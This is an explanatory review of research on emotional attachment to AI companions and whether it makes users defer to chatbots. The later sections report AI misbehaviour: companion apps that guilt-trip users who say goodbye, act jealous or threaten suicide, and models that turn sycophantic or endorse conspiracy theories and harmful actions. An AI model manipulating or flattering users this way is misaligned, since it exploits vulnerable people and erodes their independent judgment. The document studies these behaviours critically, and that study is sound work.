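# Emotional dependence on AI companions and its effect on independent judgment

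## What emotional dependence on a chatbot is, and why it might weaken judgment

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies build apps for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, but many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Some users come to feel that they cannot do without their companion. The worry is that these users will also believe the chatbot too readily and become easier to influence, making their judgment less independent.

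Users' reactions to a change in the Replika app in 2023 were an early sign of how strong the bond with a chatbot can be. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Luka then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for all users without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". On Reddit, users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

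Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer psychology at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues treated the episode as a natural experiment. For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo et al., 2024), they used software to classify the sentiment of 12,793 posts from Replika forums. Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the change, and about 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still under one percent of the total. There was no comparable swing in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 tied it to the loss of the Replika itself. The software therefore overcounts sadness, though that error should inflate the figures from before the update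 too.

In a survey by the same team, 101 users rated their Replika above a close friend on closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only a close family member. Another 120 rated how much they would mourn various things if they ceased to exist, on a 100-point scale. The average was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing a favourite app or car, which suggests that the mourning ratings measured something other than annoyance at a broken product. Both groups came from fan forums, so these results describe enthusiasts. A randomised experiment used a broader sample of 320 users of various companion apps. Those who imagined an update that turned their companion cold scored 51 on mourning, against 8 for those who imagined no change. An offer to restore the old version lowered the score from 51 to 39.

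ChatGPT users reacted in a similar way, if less strongly, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the reportedly cooler GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports De Freitas's later study of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of the two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. De Freitas cautions that the study captures wording rather than clinical diagnoses, and that Reddit posters are a self-selecting group. A Syracuse University researcher read 1,482 posts from the campaign to bring GPT-4o back and found emotional attachment in only about 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. People protested mainly because OpenAI had forced the switch on them.

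### Dependence, heavy use and practical reliance

Attachment, in the loose sense common in this field, is an emotional bond with a chatbot, and sadness at losing access to it is one sign. Emotional dependence is attachment strong enough that the person feels they need the chatbot and is distressed without it. Both differ from heavy use. A programmer who uses ChatGPT all day and couldn't meet a deadline without it may rely on it only practically, feeling no more for it than for any good tool. Someone who talks to a companion for ten minutes before bed may be emotionally dependent on it if they can't sleep when the app is down. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the same point: similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment or with a central role in how a person manages distress.

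Many "AI dependence" questionnaires borrow their items from research on smartphone or social media addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that items about craving or withdrawal may mix emotional with functional dependence, so a high score could come from the programmer or from the person who cannot sleep. Newer questionnaires try to measure the emotional bond itself. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item scale, which its developers tested on 1,259 people, that separately measures felt closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI.

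Deference means adopting another's judgment in place of one's own because it is theirs. A patient defers if she takes a drug because her doctor said so, but not if she reads the trials and comes to agree. Autonomy means governing one's beliefs, values and actions by one's own reflection, though philosophers dispute what that requires.

### How many people use chatbots this way

In a 2026 survey reported by Gawel (2026) in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among those in severe psychological distress, almost half had. Boles cites a 2026 poll in which 27 percent of Americans said they use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. The figure may be higher among teenagers. Drexel University's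 *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* gives an estimate that more than half of US teenagers regularly use companion chatbots.

These figures cover many kinds of use. The 27 percent could include someone who once asked ChatGPT how to word a text to an ex. The share of people who are emotionally dependent can therefore be no higher than these figures, and is probably much lower.

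Much of this attachment forms on systems not sold as companions. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who keep companions on general-purpose chatbots and try to preserve them by, for example, writing standing instructions for how the chatbot should behave, or moving the companion to another company's platform when a model update spoils it. However, the typical bond with an assistant seems weaker. Replika users in one study ranked their companion above every human relationship except family, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships, according to the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*.

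### Whether it is really attachment

Psychologists disagree about whether "attachment" is the right word. In attachment theory, which grew out of work on infants and their caregivers, it means that a person wants to stay close to a figure, turns to it for comfort in distress (a safe haven), draws enough security from it to explore the world (a secure base), and suffers when separated from it. The clinical psychologist Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots against this definition in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) summarises their findings. People form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Addiction requires loss of control, neglect of other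 priorities, or continued use despite real harm, and relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not meet those criteria. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) had already questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction".

The review team no longer had its original search logs, so it had to verify the sources afterwards, and it does not present the 12 studies as a complete set. The review also stops at 2025. Finding no proof in 12 studies, few of which may have set out to test all four functions, does not show that the attachment is absent.

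De Freitas disagrees, arguing in a May 2026 working paper that users of AI companions show all four markers. He calls the companions "hyper attachment objects" because they offer instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection. Some of the evidence relayed by the HBS AI Institute is thin. One study had 14 Replika users, who made the app part of their lunch breaks and bedtime routines. The evidence also includes a high closeness rating, which is not itself one of the four markers. Distress at separation has the best support, from the Replika and GPT-5 episodes. De Freitas does not regard attachment as harmful in itself. He distinguishes secure attachment, which can make people more resilient, from dysfunctional attachment, which brings anxiety and may develop when the companion responds inconsistently.

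People can be swayed by someone they merely like, so this dispute has little bearing on judgment. The important question is whether the bond, whatever psychologists call it, changes how a person weighs what the chatbot tells them.

### From a bond to weaker judgment

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) explain how that could happen. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so the warning came largely from inside a company that builds such systems. Their reasoning is spread over two chapters with different purposes.

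Chapter 10, "Anthropomorphism", is about the tendency to attribute human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to non-human things. Gabriel and colleagues regard this as largely involuntary. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to fill in what they don't know about a machine, and they do it more when they are lonely. Certain features trigger this tendency. A chatbot may call itself "I", describe a personal history or say it is sad. It may make claims about the relationship, such as "You're my best friend" or "I feel lonely when you're not around", or mention the user's favourite band from an earlier chat. A human name, voice or face has a similar effect. Developers add some of these features on purpose, while others come from training data, most of which was written by people, who write about their own lives.

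Emotional dependence doesn't require the user to believe the chatbot is human. Participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), who used Replika or ChatGPT, formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities. Gabriel and colleagues cite similar experiments from the 1990s, in which people were polite to computers they knew were machines.

The chapter then turns to trust, which is fine when it matches what a system can actually do. But repeated friendly exchanges with a human-like system also create trust based on a feeling of closeness, which is no evidence that the system is right. Users who trust in this way disclose more, the chatbot responds warmly, and they disclose more again. The resulting attachment gives the AI, and the company behind it, considerable influence over what users think and feel. Users may feel compelled to endorse the views of a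 beloved companion, or may hand decisions over to it entirely. On this account, their autonomy suffers even if nobody meant to manipulate them.

In a passage headed "Exploiting emotional dependence on AI assistants" (Chapter 11, "Appropriate Relationships"), Gabriel and colleagues apply a test from medicine, where consent counts only if the patient is capable of giving it, informed, and free from coercion. Attachment ranges from harmless forms, like a child's love of a toy, to cases where a person finds it difficult or impossible to part with the technology. In those cases, they argue, users could become less able to make free and informed decisions, because they may no longer weigh the relevant information carefully or may feel that they have no acceptable alternative. For example, if a companion urges a lonely subscriber to buy a more expensive plan, he may not stop to compare prices, and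 refusing may feel like letting down a friend.

A developer could exploit this dependence by designing personas that keep people engaged, or by drawing out private data for targeted advertising or surveillance. Chapter 10 also covers outsiders who exploit the bond for private gain. People exploit one another's dependence too, but Gabriel and colleagues see a greater imbalance with chatbots, because your anger can affect a friend who abuses your trust but not a chatbot, which has no feelings. They treat practical reliance separately, as "material dependence". Their example is a visually impaired person who passes up a support programme because an AI assistant already helps with navigation, and who is stranded if the developer withdraws the assistant.

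Against emotional dependence they make three recommendations:

- Developers should not design assistants to create it, for instance by having them tell users that they were missed. This applies with special force to products for children and lonely people.
- Developers and researchers should look for ways to test for dependence and reduce it. Therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance, offer a model.
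- Developers should find ways to respect autonomy over the whole course of the relationship, since nobody ticking a box on the first day can foresee how a year of conversations might change their beliefs and preferences.

The anthropomorphism chapter recommends that developers weigh the benefit of each human-like feature against its likely harm before building it in, and that systems disclose that they are AI. Disclosure looks like the weaker safeguard for companions, because many attached users already know they are talking to an AI. The chapter's more promising suggestion is to add small obstacles that prompt people to think for themselves, such as a delay before the advice appears.

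The argument holds only if human-like behaviour in a chatbot produces attachment, attachment produces deference, and that deference reduces the person's autonomy. In 2024 it was largely a prediction. There was already evidence that people bonded with chatbots, and Gabriel and colleagues could cite experiments in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's opinions. But those experiments tested the effect of biased text, not of attachment to the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues wrote almost entirely about what dependence "could" or "may" do to people's decisions.

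## How attachment to a chatbot forms, and what it does to loneliness

Outside researchers could not easily check these predictions because the companies hold the conversations. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of ChatGPT. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), searched more than 3 million real conversations for affective use, meaning emotional use such as seeking comfort or expressing affection.

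To protect privacy, only a language model read the conversations. It sorted them using 25 yes-or-no questions, called classifiers. Five of the questions are broad, such as whether the user seems lonely or seems to depend on ChatGPT for emotional support. A yes to one of these leads to narrower questions, such as whether the user expressed affection or ChatGPT called the user "honey". The classifiers make mistakes, and the researchers checked each against only a small set of examples. But about 400 of the users had answered a survey, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, so the classifiers do seem to pick up something real.

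Phang and colleagues studied people who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud. They counted anyone who ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on any one day as a "power user" and used a random sample of the feature's users as controls. Power users triggered every classifier for affective use more often than controls did, in some cases more than twice as often. But a small group produced most of the affective use. Among the roughly 6,000 power users the researchers examined closely, most almost never triggered a typical classifier, while a few in the top tenth triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

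The two groups differed less in the survey, which drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from controls and 1,743 from power users. Only a minority of either group saw ChatGPT as a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to do so and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. The respondents had chosen to answer a pop-up, so they may not be typical.

The researchers also followed power users for up to three months. Affective use mostly held steady or declined, though it grew in a minority. They could not tell whether the growth came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from a change in these people's lives, such as a divorce. The uneven distribution also complicates any experiment on ordinary users, because an average can hide a strong effect on a few people.

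### The 28-day trial

The other study was a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed it. Some typed, some spoke to a version with a neutral, professional voice, and some spoke to a version with a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. Within each of these groups, some received daily personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), some received impersonal topics, and some talked about whatever they liked. That made nine conditions of roughly 109 people each. Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

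- loneliness, from 1 to 4
- contact with family and friends, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5
- problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences, also scored from 1 to 5 in the published outcome list

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that, at equal amounts of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, though these advantages shrank with heavier use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. In the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the team found no significant effect of any assigned condition.

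The March comparisons adjusted for time spent chatting, but the assigned condition had itself changed that time. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.4. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was therefore a more unusual participant than someone who talked for ten minutes, so comparing the two could show a difference that the voice did not cause.

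This trial's null result is only weak evidence against the simple claim that an expressive voice creates attachment. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and after the first week their mean score for emotional dependence was only 1.45 out of 5. They also could not choose the voice, and many could not choose the topic, whereas people who grow attached to a chatbot usually sought out the conversations themselves.

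In the revised paper, people who chose to use ChatGPT more still had worse outcomes, whatever their experimental condition. In the March version, they were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This cannot show that the extra use caused these outcomes, because the researchers did not randomise how long people chatted. Phang and colleagues report that participants who had less social contact at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more. Adjusting for starting scores removes part of this problem, but it does not account for someone who loses a partner in the second week, becomes lonelier, and turns to the chatbot as a result.

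The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the change of season could explain both changes.

People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, tended to depend on it more. This fits Gabriel and colleagues' account, in which trust and closeness reinforce each other. But the correlation doesn't show whether trust leads to dependence or the reverse.

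*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, compared participants' answers at the start and end to whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those given personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for a human fell by 5.4 percent and preference for AI rose by 9.5 percent. Preferences barely changed among those given impersonal topics.

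This does not contradict the null result, because the question was not one of the four outcomes. A person can become more willing to tell ChatGPT about an argument with a sister without becoming lonelier or feeling any need for ChatGPT. The contrast between topics makes a general shift in attitudes to AI a less likely explanation. However, Shi and colleagues report before-and-after changes for each group rather than a statistical test of the difference between groups, and they acknowledge that people may not act on their stated preferences. If the finding holds up, it suggests that people can get into the habit of confiding in a chatbot before a questionnaire shows any dependence.

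### Varying how much the chatbot seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test with 3,534 participants. The researchers randomised how relationship-seeking the model was, meaning how much it acted to build a bond with the user, for example by showing emotion or personal interest. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, that they could add to make its replies warmer and more personal or subtract to make them colder and more formal. This let them control the level of relationship-seeking precisely, and unlike a written instruction, the setting held even when a user asked the model to behave differently.

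In the main trial, 2,028 British adults enrolled to talk to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed their own lives or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

Each week, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" on a 100-point scale, as a measure of separation distress. Users of the relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher on average than users of the cold ones. They also scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and 14 points higher on seeing the AI more as a friend and less as a tool. Unlike the ChatGPT trial, this one showed that a chatbot's behaviour can cause at least mild attachment.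 Memory made little difference to attachment.

The reliance measure is the most relevant to judgment. It combined two statements, one about wanting to discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice. Relationship-seeking raised this score by 2.7 points, which was only just statistically significant. Users did not find the warmer versions more helpful, so better advice probably does not explain the increase.

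The topic of conversation mattered more. Reliance was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed their own lives than among people who discussed policy, even though the first group rated the AI as less helpful. Part of this gap may arise because a suggestion about how to apologise to a friend is easier to act on than an argument about national policy, and acting on advice does not always mean deferring to it.

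Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest version, which put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

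Over the month, users came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less but grew more attached to them. In the first conversation, users rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because users had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the cold ones more. Yet separation distress grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Users of those versions were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting it, since a smoker may enjoy each cigarette less but want it as much as ever.

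There are reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and some sadness at a goodbye is normal. As a check on the questionnaire answers, Kirk and colleagues also let participants stay a little longer to say goodbye to the AI. About 44 percent did, but on average the relationship-seeking versions led to no more goodbyes than the cold ones.

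The researchers then sorted participants by how their own ratings had changed. In 23 percent, distress at separation grew while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependency may be forming. They estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, or about four more in every hundred. Combining a relationship-seeking model with personal conversations raised the estimate to one for every 11. The pattern reflects only the direction in which people's feelings changed, so these figures are not rates of addiction.

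People felt a little better right after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but after four weeks it had made no detectable difference to their emotional health or to their loneliness and social connection. People who discussed their own lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy. However, they were no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy group was better off than that group. The comparison with the single-session group was not randomised, but it suggests that the personal conversations did no direct harm and only lacked the benefit that came from discussing policy.

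Steering the model to be more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37 percent at the coldest setting tested to 89 percent at the warmest, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of settings. It is therefore unclear whether participants grew attached because the chatbot seemed to care about them, because it kept telling them they were right, or both.

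### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

Some dependence might be worth it if the bond relieved loneliness, and chatbots do seem to help in the short run. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that people felt less lonely right after using an AI companion, and that this happened consistently over a week. A 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic bot helped about as much as talking to a person, according to Knowledge at Wharton. These experiments measured relief within minutes of a chat, so they cannot show whether people become less lonely overall.

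A 2026 trial at the University of British Columbia compared three daily activities over two weeks among 296 first-semester students. One group texted a fellow student they did not know, another chatted with "Sam", a bot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students who texted a person and by about 2 percent among those who used the bot, no more than among those who kept a journal (404 Media, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*).

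Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person than to Sam, and the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that looking after someone else helps people feel less alone. Students who chatted with Sam were in a less negative mood afterwards than those who wrote in a journal, and the researchers stress that they found no evidence of harm. They add that students are surrounded by potential friends, so a chatbot might do more for an isolated older person.

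A much larger French trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants. The AI group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the controls, and ate more dinners alone. Fréget suggests that some conversations may prolong brooding and make people less inclined to go out or call someone.

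This trial has the comparison group that the ChatGPT trial lacked, and it can detect effects too small for a study of 300 students to find. Its result is also compatible with the null result for loneliness in Kirk and colleagues' main comparison. They compared warm AI with cold AI, whereas the French team compared additional AI conversations with ordinary life. If time with any chatbot displaces time with people, making the chatbot colder would not restore the time with people. Still, people who talk to an AI because researchers asked them to may respond differently from those who seek it out.

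Chatbots may displace human contact and add to loneliness even when users have no emotional bond with them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or a single day. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Those who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. One in five participants dropped out before the end, more of them from the one-day group, which makes the small effect less certain.

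Over a longer period, loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to be lonelier later, and people who became lonelier tended to use chatbots more later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected.

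Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and warned against calling them a spiral, since some other change in a person's life could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. The study also makes comparisons between attached users and everyone else harder to interpret. If lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots, loneliness rather than attachment could explain a difference in how readily the two groups accept advice.

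## Whether attached users defer more and are easier to influence

People often follow advice from a chatbot they have no bond with. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments for both answers. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these arguments before asking them about such a dilemma. Participants tended to side with the argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80 percent said they would have given the same answer without it.

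People also follow AI advice when making decisions about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three-quarters later said they had followed its advice.

A high rate of advice-taking among Replika users would therefore be weak evidence that attachment makes people easier to influence. Researchers would need to show that attached users follow more advice, or worse advice, than they would accept from a chatbot they felt nothing for.

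### Attachment in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study to bear on this question is by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and their collaborators. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations, sampled at random from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would lead the user away from the facts or from their own values. It comes in three kinds:

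- **Reality distortion:** Claude encourages a false or unfounded belief, for instance by agreeing that a few technical glitches prove someone is spying on the user.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands a moral judgment over to Claude, for instance by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over a decision or action that depends on their values, for instance by sending a love interest messages that Claude wrote word for word.

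A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,000 or so on each kind of distortion, from none to severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors", which Sharma and colleagues expected to make harm more likely. One was attachment, which counted as severe if the user's identity had become bound up with the AI ("I don't know who I am without you"). The others were authority projection (treating Claude's judgment as superior to one's own), reliance on Claude to get through the day, and vulnerability, such as being in crisis.

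Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. When Sharma and colleagues also counted moderate cases, they found disempowerment potential in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

The researchers use the word "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a user does next. Some transcripts, however, contained signs of actual harm. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048 percent of the sampled conversations (roughly 700), and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). The researchers found no clear case of actual value judgment distortion.

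Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, these signs of actual harm were more common when any of the four amplifying factors was more severe, and the increase was largest for authority projection and attachment. This is the best evidence from everyday use that attachment is associated with poor judgment.

This correlation doesn't show that attachment causes poor judgment. A user whose marriage is collapsing, for example, may both become attached to Claude and make decisions they regret. Attached users may also be more likely than others to come back and tell Claude how a decision turned out, so more of their regrets would be recorded. Since the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, they could not check whether the attachment came before the bad decision.

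The ratings add some doubt because the same model rated both attachment and harm, so an emotional transcript could raise both scores. As a check, a person labelled 50 conversations. The model's ratings of distortion potential and amplifying factors matched that person's exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time. But for signs of actual harm, the researchers could check the model against only a handful of examples.

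### What companion users ask for

Claude is a general assistant, and few of its users treat it as a partner. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. It found at least one behaviour it associated with emotional overreliance in 72 of the conversations. This category is broad and includes simply treating the chatbot as a genuine companion.

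One of the 14 behaviours is "emotional deference to AI", which means giving the chatbot authority over emotionally important judgments, such as whether the user is overthinking a problem in their relationship. Nguyen and colleagues found this in 13 conversations, compared with 22 for trusting the chatbot's personal advice and 16 for seeking comfort from it.

A user can evidently depend on a companion without accepting everything it says. One woman relied so heavily on her companion's advice about her boyfriend that she told it she would hold it responsible if they broke up and things went badly. Yet when the companion kept blaming her troubles on her own emotional patterns, she objected that she was not naive and didn't need rescuing.

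The researchers also found harm connected to the chatbot in 12 conversations. Where deference and harm appeared together, the most common harm was dependency, with six instances. That fits the idea that dependence and deference go together, but six instances from self-selected donors are far too few to show which comes first. Users also asked for a verdict more often than the transcripts show them acting on one.

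### Companions that discourage leaving

A companion may influence its user without giving any advice. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 16 people described romantic relationships they had with AI companions in early adulthood, and most also shared excerpts from their chats. Many of the companions asked for care. When one man mentioned he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking what was wrong. Another companion reacted jealously to a user's real boyfriend, so she started calling him her "boy best friend".

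This kind of pressure can also make money. One woman's companion would angrily block her after an argument. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often companion apps put emotional pressure on users who say goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user on six apps, exchange a few messages and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app. On Replika, Character.AI and three similar apps, 37 percent of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that there was more to tell. None of the replies on Flourish, a wellness app, used one.

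They then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 Americans chatted for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Those who got an ordinary goodbye back stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read that Jessie wanted to say one more thing stayed for 98 seconds, mostly out of curiosity. A needier reply ("I exist solely for you, remember?") kept people for 42 seconds. In a sample of participants who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

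None of these people were attached to Jessie, whom they had met 15 minutes earlier. In a second experiment, hinting at something more to say worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The tactics therefore work without a bond, but the experiments cannot show whether a bond makes them stronger. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, though De Freitas and colleagues think it might matter more in longer or more intimate relationships.

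Two women in the interviews described such pleas. One had decided to delete Replika, but its farewell made her wonder whether she should. The other was frightened when her companion threatened suicide if she left. Both relationships still ended. Keeping someone in a chat for an extra minute is also a much smaller effect than changing what they believe.

Megan Garcia alleged far more serious harm in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, her lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI. She sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the complaint, she alleged that he had grown deeply attached to a chatbot persona, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrawn from his offline activities. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, assuming the allegations were true, as courts do at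 that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

### Why warmth is a weak test of a bond

Two experiments suggest that emotional language can make a chatbot less convincing, which seems to count against the worry. The first, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), asked 407 British participants about a flood barrier for a fictional city. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and a chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Its arguments were always the same, but in some versions it added greetings, praise and emojis.

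The plain version weakened people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring the explanation to the participant's job or hobbies alone each reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but a chatbot that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Warmth did not detectably change people's final decisions. With every version, more than half of those who had first accepted the experts' recommendation later rejected it.

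The results for trust also differed from what Gabriel and colleagues' account would suggest. People who considered the chatbot competent moved further away from the experts, while those with more emotional trust in it moved less. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust only after the decision, so it may have resulted from the conversation rather than caused the change.

In the second experiment, *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used an AI model to write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot behaved like a companion in some way, for instance by describing its feelings or calling the user "my darling". More than 4,000 people in two studies then rated the chatbots in them. Companion-like behaviour made readers trust the chatbots slightly less on average, and claims of a relationship with the user lowered trust most consistently.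 Negative reactions tended to be stronger among people who seldom used AI.

These results are evidence against the idea that friendly wording makes people compliant, but they are much weaker evidence about a bond that has lasted for months. A reader who sees a chatbot call a stranger "my darling" may find it creepy, but the words may mean something different to a user who chose that companion, has told it about her divorce and would grieve if it disappeared. She may also remember times when its advice helped. People who dislike this kind of talk probably stop using companion apps early, so those who stay are the ones who like it.

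In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users grew more attached to the relationship-seeking chatbots over the weeks even as they liked them less, and they reported relying on them slightly more. An experiment with a single conversation could miss such an effect. The type of decision also matters, and the flood-barrier experiment did not test personal decisions such as whether to leave a partner.

### Agreement instead of deference

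An AI companion can worsen someone's judgment in two ways. A woman who isn't sure whether her sister meant to insult her may trust her companion enough to believe it when it calls the sister toxic. She has then deferred to it. If she was already convinced that the insult was deliberate and the companion merely agreed, the opinion is still her own, but the companion didn't tell her she might be wrong, as a friend might have.

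*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments, 1,604 participants received either sycophantic or more critical responses about a conflict. In one experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the AI. Those who got sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

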